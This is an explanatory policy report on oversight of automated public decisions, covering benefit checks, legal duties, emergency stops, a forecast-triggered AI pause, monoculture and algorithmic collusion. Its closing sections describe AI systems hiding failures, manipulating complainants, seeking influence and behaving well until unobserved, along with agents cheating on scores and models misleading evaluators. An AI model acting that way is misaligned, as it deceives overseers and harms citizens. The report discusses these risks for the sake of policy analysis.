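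The government estimated that about 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify for the grant, but it budgeted for only 10.5 million. Twala concluded that the government kept using the checks to save money by limiting the number of recipients. The ruling struck down the bank and database checks, the online-only requirement and the ban on new evidence. It also defined income as money people receive regularly from work, business or investments, and ordered a plan to raise the grant and the income limit.

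The checks have continued despite this. *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025) reports that the High Court gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Government lawyers said that about 15 million people were on the system and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). They also said that the changes could cost up to R139 billion a year, including a larger grant and a higher income limit. The court had not ruled by 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the government had extended the grant to March 2028. About eight million people receive it.

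The argument about paralysis is strongest if a person must process every application, but reviewing only disputed refusals would take much less work. Of the 15 million people on the system, about 6.5 million were not receiving the grant in August. If a tenth of them sent in evidence each month and each case took ten minutes, SASSA would need about 750 full-time reviewers. That is a lot of staff, but SASSA pays out more than R3 billion a month through the grant.

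### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, reject an output and interrupt the system. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also assess the risks to fundamental rights before using the system, and tell people when it uses high-risk AI to make decisions about them. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

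These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, the Arkansas formula or the South African checks even if they had been in Europe, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies whatever the technology. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A national law can authorise such decisions, but it must include suitable safeguards for people's rights.

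The word "solely" could let an agency avoid the rule by adding an official who signs everything. European regulators say that human involvement has to be meaningful. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court narrowed the loophole by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same argument could apply to a benefits office that nearly always followed a risk score.

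US federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires them to test high-impact AI systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to stop the systems from causing serious harm. Affected people should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring each system into compliance or stop using it, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum does not cover state programmes such as the one in Arkansas, and a later administration can replace it.

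Americans also have older protections that apply to formulas as well as AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. Medicaid rules generally let people keep their existing services during an appeal if they ask for a hearing before the cut takes effect.

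### Approval by legislators

A vote before a system starts could prevent harm that later reviewers would struggle to undo. Green proposes that an agency show that an algorithm is suitable, and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight, before getting democratic approval. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* sets out a version for the US Congress. Congress would ban AI by default in certain fields, possibly including criminal investigation, prosecution and domestic intelligence. To use a system in one of these fields, the president would have to submit its design, test results, permitted users and safeguards, and Congress would have to pass a law approving it. Congress could also set an expiry date and specify which later changes needed another vote.

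The proposal is based on the idea that civil servants limit abuse of power because they can refuse illegal orders, whereas a government could build AI to obey them. It acknowledges the objection that Congress is gridlocked, polarised and short of technical expertise, and so recommends a new office of experts with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. Congress could still block a useful system out of hostility or approve a dangerous one out of loyalty.

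The proposal does not include benefits among its suggested fields, and it would approve many narrow AI systems in advance, so the vote would not have covered something like Robodebt. The general idea of requiring a vote would still have helped in Australia. The royal commission concluded that a law to permit averaging would certainly have met opposition from Parliament and the public, and ministers avoided that debate by going ahead without such a law.

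The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which gives out about $77 billion a year, is planning a large system that could raise similar questions. In September 2026, *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (Bracken, 2026) described a tool that would collect the invoice or contract behind every payment a grant recipient makes to a supplier. HUD had tried the tool with ten recipients and aimed to launch it on 30 September. None of the dozens of housing organisations and think tanks that Bracken contacted knew about it, and it did not appear in HUD's published list of AI uses, which the department was updating.

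Collecting invoices could expose fraud, and nothing in HUD's description implies that the AI would cut off funding by itself. Critics worry that small organisations could not afford to contest its errors and that officials could use it for political ends. Suppose the tool wrongly flagged 1% of a million legitimate payments. If officials queried each flag, recipients would have to explain 10,000 invoices. A badly scanned receipt might leave a small shelter unable to pay its staff if each flag froze the grant. Before the tool goes live, HUD should therefore decide what a flag can trigger and how a recipient can contest it.

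### The case against overrides

Officials who can correct mistakes can also use that power to do favours, as Colombia's falsified poverty scores show. Their discretion can also let prejudice back in. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines bail in Kentucky, where the law recommended release without a cash payment for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to reject that recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

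Many overrides are also bad decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it. But human judgement can also reduce racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that automatically following Allegheny County's scores would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The staff's own decisions reduced the gap to nine points.

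These results are a good reason to restrict individual overrides and to record who made each one and why. They are a weaker argument against letting officials stop the system, because a stop that returns everyone to the same default gives an official little chance to help a friend. Politicians could still misuse this power, for example by suspending an unpopular toll until after an election. An official who stops a system should therefore publish the reason at once, and the council should vote within two weeks on whether to continue the stop.

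### A stop that works

The table gives possible settings for a system that reviews home-care hours for 8,000 people every month.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Limit on change | The software can cut one person's hours by at most 10% a month and the programme's total by at most 0.5% a day. |
| Automatic stop | All cuts stop if the software reaches the daily limit, if data arrive late, or if more than 20% of recent appeals succeed. |
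| Safe default | Everyone keeps the hours that a person last approved. |
| Named official | The head of home care or a deputy on duty can stop the system without asking permission. Restarting it takes two signatures. |
| Reasons | Each letter lists the facts and the rule behind a cut, and gives a telephone number. |
| Appeal | People can submit new evidence, and their hours continue until a person decides. |
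| Expiry | The system loses its authority to cut hours after two years unless the council renews it. |

The limits on cuts, like a limit on each toll change, give staff time to notice a fault. They should apply to the total cut as well as to each person's, because a per-person limit alone would still allow a 10% cut for all 8,000 people on the same day. The software that enforces the limits should be separate from the software that calculates the hours, so that one error cannot disable both.

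The right default after a stop depends on what the stop would interrupt. For home care, keeping the old hours does little harm for a few weeks. For flood payments, doing nothing could be the worst choice, so payments should switch to a river-gauge trigger if the AI forecast fails. The agency needs to rehearse the switch at least once a year. Otherwise it may discover in an emergency that the fallback uses an old list of recipients, or that nobody remembers how to run it.

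One named official should also have a clear duty to stop the system when it goes wrong. Many people inside and outside the Australian government had evidence that Robodebt was wrong, but the scheme continued for years. Naming one official makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else will act. Stopping the system should not cause that official to lose a bonus or miss a savings target.

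A useful explanation includes the fact that changed the result. Someone who is told "Your hours fell from 56 to 32 because we recorded that you can get out of bed without help" has a specific statement to dispute, which they wouldn't have if told only that "the assessment determined your hours". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the welfare agency generally stop pursuing a debt while the person disputes it.

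Continuing payments during an appeal costs an agency less than the total it pays out, because it owed some of that money anyway. Suppose an agency cuts 1,000 people's benefits by $200 a month, 300 of them appeal, and each appeal takes two months. Continuing the payments takes $120,000. If 40% of the appeals succeed, the agency already owed $48,000 of that. The other $72,000 goes to people who lose their appeals, and is the cost of keeping 120 people from wrongly losing $400 each. This cost rises with every month of delay, which gives the agency a reason to decide quickly. Demanding the money back from everyone who loses would save more, but it would discourage people with good cases from appealing.

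Appeals can also show that a rule is wrong. If several people win for the same reason, the agency should suspend the rule for everyone and look for others in the same position. The royal commission wanted officials to report important tribunal decisions to senior staff and the tribunal to publish them. Many people don't know they can appeal or are too ill to try, so a small number of appeals doesn't by itself show that a rule is right. The agency should also check a random sample of cuts that nobody disputed.

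An expiry date ends a system unless someone argues for keeping it, whereas critics of Robodebt had to force the government to stop. Before voting on whether to keep the system, the council can require new test results, appeal figures and a record of every time someone stopped it. The law should state that only the automation expires, so that if the council misses the deadline, nurses go back to setting the hours and nobody loses care.

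## A proposal to pause AI development when forecast risk rises

In June 2026 the economist Jason Abaluck proposed that a government pause the development of advanced AI when the forecast chance of a disaster becomes too high. The pause would respond to a forecast, unlike the emergency stop for home care, which responds to faults that people have already noticed. Abaluck argues that AI companies would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so they have too little reason to slow down voluntarily. He also fears that regulators may act too late if they wait until a model shows a dangerous ability in tests.

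### How the pause would work

A government agency, or an outside body working for it, would first build several AI forecasting systems, which Abaluck calls evaluators. The evaluators could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier AI company.

Each evaluator would separately forecast the chance of named disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the companies continued with their current plans. These disasters would include a biological attack and human extinction resulting from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI. The agency would show the probabilities on a dashboard and combine them into a headline figure by a rule fixed in advance, perhaps by taking the highest.

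If that figure reached a threshold, the companies would have to stop developing more advanced models while people audited their safety. They could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

Abaluck wanted superforecasters to supplement the AI evaluators until AI was shown to forecast equally well. The best bots now roughly match superforecasters on tournament questions.

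### The example question

Abaluck wants every question to be as exact as a contract that people can bet on. His example has five parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. |
| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people. |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
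| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Role of the model | Access to GPT-7 was a necessary or substantial cause. |

The safeguards he has in mind include training GPT-7 to refuse dangerous requests and checking the identity of people who ask about high-risk biology.

The question assumes that the release goes ahead, so expecting a pause to prevent the disaster is no reason for an evaluator to give a low figure. The last part of the question excludes disasters that would have happened without GPT-7, though investigators might struggle to establish the model's role after a real attack.

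The condition can still mislead in the same way as the flu figures. OpenAI would be more likely to release GPT-7 without safeguards if its own tests had shown the model was harmless. An evaluator could therefore correctly forecast low risk, even if releasing a dangerous version without safeguards would be disastrous. The agency could reduce this problem by asking about a model that already exists and giving the evaluators its test results.

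### Triggers based on capabilities or harm

A simpler trigger is what a model can already do. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes promises of the form "if a model has this capability, these protections must be in place". In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person without specialist training well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company would then have to protect the model from theft and release it only in ways that reliably kept such advice from determined users. If it could not, it would have to hold the model back.

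People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a promise, because until a model nears the tripwire, it requires little beyond testing. A company can also test a model now, whereas a forecast of disaster may take a year to check. Abaluck objects that the capabilities companies test may be poor proxies for danger, and that a dangerous capability may appear before anyone measures it.

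Karnofsky accepts that tests can never fully rule out a capability, so he suggests a buffer: a company should act when tests show that the tripwire is near. This already involves a rough forecast. In an early policy that he quotes, OpenAI went further and promised to tighten security if its models reached a "high" level of risk or if it forecast that they would. Abaluck's plan differs mainly in that outsiders would make the forecasts and a law would enforce the result.

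Legislators could also decide now how to respond to harm if it appears. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany suggests passing measures, such as extra unemployment benefits, that would start if AI led to job losses, and others that would start if employment grew. Taxes on the wealthy could rise automatically with inequality. He considers companies' if-then promises insufficient because they do not cover every company, carry no penalties and leave each company to decide what is safe enough.

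Triggers based on harm work well for gradual changes such as job losses, which Karnofsky says his approach handles poorly. They would be useless against an attack that kills a million people, because they would take effect only after the deaths. Skladany therefore also proposes rules that tighten as models become more capable, including outright bans.

A law can also take effect only once companies can comply cheaply. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) draft a rule that would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated tool could identify the models it covered. To qualify, the tool could wrongly include or miss at most 1% of models and cost at most $10,000 per evaluation. The delay would protect small companies from expensive rules, but O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the rule might start too late if dangerous models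 arrived before the tool.

### A speed limit instead of a switch

A pause is either on or off, whereas a cap on the scale of a technology can rise over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses such a cap. In its model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. A company chooses how far to expand it in each period and cannot reverse the expansion. People learn about the technology both by expanding it and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Expanding quickly risks permanent harm, while waiting delays any benefits.

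The regulator first works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge. It chooses the scales ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on that maximise

E[ Σ βᵗ⁻¹ × *v*(θ, ℓₜ) ]

Here *v* is society's benefit in period *t*, θ indicates whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, and β, which is less than 1, gives later benefits less weight. These scales become the cap. The company can choose any scale up to the cap without charge but may not exceed it. The cap depends on what the regulator has learned so far, and a pause is a period in which the cap does not rise.

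Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives society the best worst-case result, whatever extra information the company has. The proof assumes that the company is more willing to take risks than society is. Suppose full expansion would bring society a gain of 100 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 100 if it is harmful, while the company would get the whole gain but bear only 20 of the loss. On a single decision, society would want to stop once the chance of harm passed 50%, but the company would continue until it passed 83%. The company therefore needs a maximum speed but not a minimum, because if even this company decides to stop, the evidence must be bad enough that society would want it to stop too.

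They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the cap is the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it later. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) showed that a cap that moves as the regulator learns can provide such a guarantee.

The result supports Abaluck's idea of letting new information change the speed limit, which he suggests setting with conditional forecasts. But the model has only one company, so it does not cover a race between rivals. It also assumes that the regulator interprets its information correctly, so the guarantee would not hold if the evaluators were badly calibrated. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

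### Testing forecasts of disasters

Catastrophes such as dam failures are too rare to show whether the evaluators are well calibrated. Abaluck would test them on more frequent events, including release dates, smaller security incidents and the scores of unreleased models. For example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview made a small neural network train about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled person. Evaluators could forecast how the next model would do on a similar task. Abaluck also wants to know whether their inside information would let them outperform superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions.

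Skill at these questions would only partly carry over to estimating the overall risk. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 50% chance that a model could seriously help an attacker, a 10% chance that someone would then attempt an attack within a year, and a 4% chance that the attempt would kill a million people. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.2%. Tests of the model's abilities would help check the first estimate but be little help with the other two. If the chance of an attempt were really 50%, the risk would be 1%. Testing evaluators on intermediate events is therefore more useful for rejecting poor ones than for approving good ones.

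A pause would also stop the agency from checking the forecast that caused it, because the release the forecast was about would not happen. An evaluator that exaggerated the danger could therefore trigger repeated pauses without any outcome proving it wrong.

### Where to set the threshold

Abaluck says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action, but leaves the exact threshold for separate analysis. He also concedes that his forecasts can show a need for action without showing which action would work.

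These two gaps are connected because, under the cost-loss rule, the threshold depends on how much of the loss a pause would prevent. Suppose a pause would cost $200 billion and a disaster would cost $20 trillion. A pause that was certain to prevent the disaster would be worthwhile at any risk above 1%, but one with only a one-in-ten chance of preventing it would be worthwhile only above 10%. The agency therefore cannot set a sensible threshold until it has estimated how well a pause would work.

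Abaluck expects forecasts of how well a remedy would work to depend heavily on the remedy's details. The agency could still ask for forecasts about specific safeguards. If forecasters put the risk from GPT-7 at 2% without certain biosecurity measures and 0.3% with them, requiring those measures would probably be better than pausing all development.

### When the forecast hovers near the threshold

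A noisy forecast could start and stop a pause repeatedly. Suppose the threshold is 2% and the true risk stays at 1.8% all year, so no pause is needed. The agency gets a new forecast every week, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Four possible rules would give these long-run averages:

| Pause when the forecast reaches | Resume when | Pauses a year | Share of time paused |
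|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | One forecast is below 2% | 11.1 | 31% |
| 2% | One forecast is below 1.4% | 5.5 | 66% |
| 2% | Four forecasts in a row are below 2% | 3.7 | 77% |
| 2.4% | One forecast is below 1.4% | 2.4 | 30% |

Under the first rule, companies would stop work about 11 times a year, usually for only a week or two. Lowering the forecast level at which work resumes halves the number of pauses but more than doubles the time paused. Abaluck's requirement that the forecast stay down for a fixed period has a similar effect. Also raising the level that triggers a pause, as in the last row, cuts the number of pauses without adding to the time paused.

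The last rule responds more slowly to real danger. If the true risk jumped to 2.2%, that rule would take about three weekly forecasts on average to start a pause, compared with one or two under the first rule. In practice, errors would probably persist from week to week because the evaluators would keep reading much the same records. There would then be fewer switches, but some mistaken pauses would last longer.

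Using the highest of several forecasts as the headline figure would make false alarms more common. If five disasters each had a true risk of 1.8%, and their forecasts had independent errors of the same size, the highest forecast would average about 2.3% and reach 2% in 84% of weeks. The agency would need to allow for this when choosing its threshold. It could also lower the speed limit gradually as the forecast rose, so that a small error would slow development slightly instead of stopping it.

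### Trade secrets and missing records

An evaluator built on Anthropic's Claude could expose OpenAI's code to a competitor. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators in secure facilities with no outgoing network connection. The evaluators would release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. This would protect trade secrets, but a company could contest a mistaken forecast only if the regulator let it see the explanation about its own work.

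Companies might also hide information to avoid a pause. Abaluck proposes punishing deliberate concealment that seriously hinders oversight with large fines, loss of permission to train or release advanced models, and criminal charges. Regular audits would check that the records were complete. But an audit is more likely to find a deleted file than an unrecorded discussion, so researchers could hide their most worrying results by keeping them out of their notes.

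People working inside the companies might hear about such results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commits the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and notes that bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. The AI models under review might also mislead the evaluators, and Abaluck thinks nobody can entirely prevent this.

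### Objections and adoption

Abaluck's proposal seems to have drawn no published replies, but some general objections to AI pauses apply to it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) repeats the group's earlier argument that an effective moratorium would need every government and every company in the industry to comply. A pause in one country could still delay its companies, but it might do little for global safety if rivals elsewhere caught up. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause that applies when a company ignoring them is close to building more capable models. In Abaluck's scheme, such a clause could end a pause just when the risk was highest.

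Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He runs a company that a pause would restrict, but he supports legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

No government appears to have adopted a forecast-based trigger for AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would let a judge block a model over an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). The judge would have to make a prediction, but a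 rising forecast would not automatically block a model.

Two bills introduced in California on 7 December 2026 come closer to parts of Abaluck's plan. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that AB 1 would place evaluators inside AI companies. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and could also limit how fast capabilities advance. The government would decide how those limits change over time. Another bill in the package would impose an outright moratorium. If SB 27 passes, officials could consult evaluators' forecasts when setting the limits, and record how accurate the forecasts prove before any law makes a pause automatic.

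## Risks when many public decisions are delegated at once

Some risks appear only when many agencies delegate decisions at the same time, so an audit of any one system would not find them. A city can test its housing optimiser, protect it from gaming and give a named official the power to stop it, and still be exposed to these risks.

### When every programme makes the same mistake

Suppose five people are each entitled to help from five programmes, and every programme wrongly refuses one of them:

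| Programme | Refused, with separate models | Refused, with one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Rent grants | Omar | Ruth |
| Childcare | Pavel | Ruth |
| Disability support | Ruth | Ruth |
| Job training | Lin | Ruth |
| Heating aid | Grace | Ruth |

Everyone gets help from four programmes when the models are separate, but Ruth gets no help at all when the programmes share a model. An auditor of any single programme would find an error rate of 20% in both cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) uses a similar comparison to argue for studying what happens to each person across all decision-makers.

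Researchers call reliance on one algorithm, or on closely related ones, algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure its effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If five programmes each failed 20% of people independently, about 0.03% of people would be failed by all five. If all five used the same model, with the same 20% error rate, they would all fail the same 20% of people, and the ratio would be 625. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

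Agencies often share suppliers. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same service to screen résumés. Buying from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

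Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not an error rate.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, come closer to separating the two. They had ten models choose between invented job candidates, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from better agreement about qualifications, which is partly good news. But after post-training the rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones,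 a difference that qualifications do not explain.

AI forecasters can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. This figure overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro subtracted the same outcome from each model's forecast, which would make even unrelated forecasts have correlated errors. Still, a region whose flood, health and employment agencies all used related models could miss several parts of one crisis at once.

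Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry is exaggerated. If employers have a fixed number of jobs, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people end up without one. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct. They accept that the result changes if each decision-maker admits everyone above a fixed score, because separate algorithms then give more people at least one acceptance. A shelter with 100 beds is like the job market in their argument, but a benefit open to everyone below an income limit is closer to the fixed-score case. Ruth's example involves five refusals either way, but her losing all five kinds of help probably does more harm than five people losing one each.

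Shared algorithms can also waste information. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decision-makers can make worse choices overall when they share an algorithm, even one that is more accurate for each of them alone. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single system could combine many algorithms and keep the benefit of variety, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

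### When algorithms react to one another

The parking price with a gain of 0.15 settled because each adjustment halved its error. Suppose a neighbouring council uses the same rule for its own car park, and an extra dollar at either car park deters ten drivers, five of whom go to the other. If one price starts ten cents too high and the other ten cents too low, each adjustment reverses the gap between them and makes it 25% larger. After ten adjustments, the 20-cent gap has grown to $1.86. Testing either rule with the other price held fixed would not reveal the problem.

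An optimiser can also meet its objective by making another optimiser's objective harder to meet. If two cities each use an optimiser to reduce the number of people sleeping on their streets, each could do so by buying those people bus tickets to the other city.

The best evidence on interacting algorithms concerns sellers. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated competing sellers that set prices with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. As Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, the sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. They punished price cuts with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds.

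Fast reactions make such punishment effective. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts its rival earns $1,500 a day until the rival responds, and then a week-long price war reduces both to $600 a day. If the rival takes a week to respond, undercutting gains $3,500 and the war costs $2,800, so undercutting is profitable. If the rival's software responds within an hour, undercutting gains only about $21 before the same $2,800 loss, so neither station has a reason to try it.

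German petrol stations seem to have behaved in this way after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often stations changed prices and how quickly they reacted to rivals. Adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, put the average increase at about 15%, and at almost 40% where every station had adopted, compared with similar markets where none had. Stations in those markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. The researchers could not tell whether rivals used the same software, and they identified adopters only indirectly,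 but better demand forecasts alone would not easily explain the pattern.

Language models can settle on high prices without long training. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they charged more than the competitive price. With one wording of the instructions, their profits were close to a monopolist's. With another, which mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, they charged less, but still more than the competitive price. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into an agent's notes, that agent charged more. The main results also held for GPT-5.2.

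How a seller sets up its agent can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where every buyer chooses the cheapest seller, which should push prices close to cost. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full record of rivals' prices could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their plans every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. An auditor who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

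None of these experiments involved a public optimiser. A government might first encounter the problem as a buyer, for instance if competing road contractors let AI agents write their bids. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulated auctions.

### When officials can no longer take over

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month, and a caseworker needs half an hour for each. The work takes about 36 full-time staff. After automating it, the office keeps six people to handle appeals. If the office then stops the system, those six can decide about 1,700 claims a month, and more than 8,000 people will be waiting by the end of the first month. The head of the office still has the legal power to stop the system but would harm thousands of people by using it.

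Hiring 30 people would not fully solve this, because experienced staff would have to train them. If 15% of experienced staff leave each year, only 44% remain after five years. Information also disappears, because an automated system collects only what its form asks for, while caseworkers who visited applicants may have noted damp walls or an unpaid carer. The safe default in the home-care example returns applicants to the hours that a person last approved, so it becomes less safe as those approvals age.

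South Africa's grant checks already show part of this problem, since government lawyers opposed the ruling partly by arguing that the agency could not cope with processing claims by hand. There is less evidence that officials lose skill, but a study of doctors offers a useful comparison. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI assistance and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain some of the drop, and deciding a benefit claim takes different skills from performing a colonoscopy.

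An office could limit the loss by having staff decide a random 5% of claims without seeing the system's answer. In this example, that would be 500 claims a month, enough work for about two people. They would stay in practice and produce new records that do not depend on the system.

### From weaker oversight to lost control

Some AI safety researchers think that problems like these could eventually leave people unable to direct their own institutions. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society much better at getting "what we can measure". A police force, for example, could lower reported crime without preventing crime. At first, people's lives would improve along with the measures. Later, systems would improve the measures by hiding failures and manipulating the people who might complain. Christiano also warns that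 training could produce AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only until they can get away with behaving badly.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people might not simply reverse course. If AI systems did almost all the work, people would have no other way to get it done, and the systems might be able to prevent a reversal.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that citizens could lose influence over the state even if AI systems do not seek power. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives people bargaining power because they can strike, refuse orders or leave. If AI did most of this work, a government could ignore its citizens with fewer consequences for itself. Competition would still push governments and companies to replace people, and those that gained economic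 influence could use it to change laws and public opinion.

The combined argument has several premises, and the evidence for them varies:

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Pursuing a proxy too hard can damage what matters. | Strong, including harm from hospital targets |
| AI favours measurable goals more than human institutions do. | Disputed |
| Governments will delegate most important decisions. | Weak, since most recorded uses advise officials |
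| Delegation will become hard to reverse. | A few cases, but little measurement |
| Governments that depend less on citizens will serve them less. | Some historical support, but no direct test with AI |
| Courts, elections and competition will not correct the problem in time. | Mixed |

### Objections and replies

Institutions pursued crude measures long before AI, and England's hospital targets probably did more good than harm. The LessWrong post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* therefore focuses on Christiano's premise that AI widens the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals. This premise was more obviously true in 2019, when a machine-learning system usually needed a numerical score. A language model can read complaints and follow an instruction to treat applicants with respect, which makes some neglected goals easier to pursue. But developers still use scores to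 train these models, and AI agents sometimes cheat to raise a score. An optimiser can also try thousands of plans without anyone agreeing to each one, whereas a hospital manager who games a target needs staff to cooperate.

Elections are a serious objection to the claim that states will neglect people whose work they do not need. Pensioners do little paid work, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A supporter of the claim could reply that elections protect people only while officials, police and soldiers respect the results. If AI did those jobs, a leader who ignored an election would need fewer people to cooperate. This danger is plausible, but it depends on governments handing policing and defence to AI, a much larger step than automating grants.

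Competition corrects mistakes when customers notice bad service and can leave, but a tenant usually cannot choose another housing office. The case of the German petrol stations also suggests that automation can weaken competition. Courts helped end Robodebt, but only after it had run for years.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI badly damaged the economy and the state, it might also damage the investment and supply chains that AI development needs. Such a collapse would be a poor safeguard, but it could stop disempowerment before people lost control for good.

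Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations can. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but in need of serious reform. Most governments have so far used AI cautiously, which fits this view. Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems, but it helps only if somebody uses that time, because the process *Gradual Disempowerment* describes is also slow. A single agency can still automate quickly, as Australia's welfare agency did with Robodebt.

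### Signs an observer could measure

Governments could track their dependence on automated decisions before anyone settles the larger argument:

| Sign | Measurement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed on review | Percentage of reviewed decisions that staff change | A low figure may mean an accurate system or passive reviewers. |
| Independent suppliers | Each supplier's share of automated decisions | Several suppliers may resell one model. |
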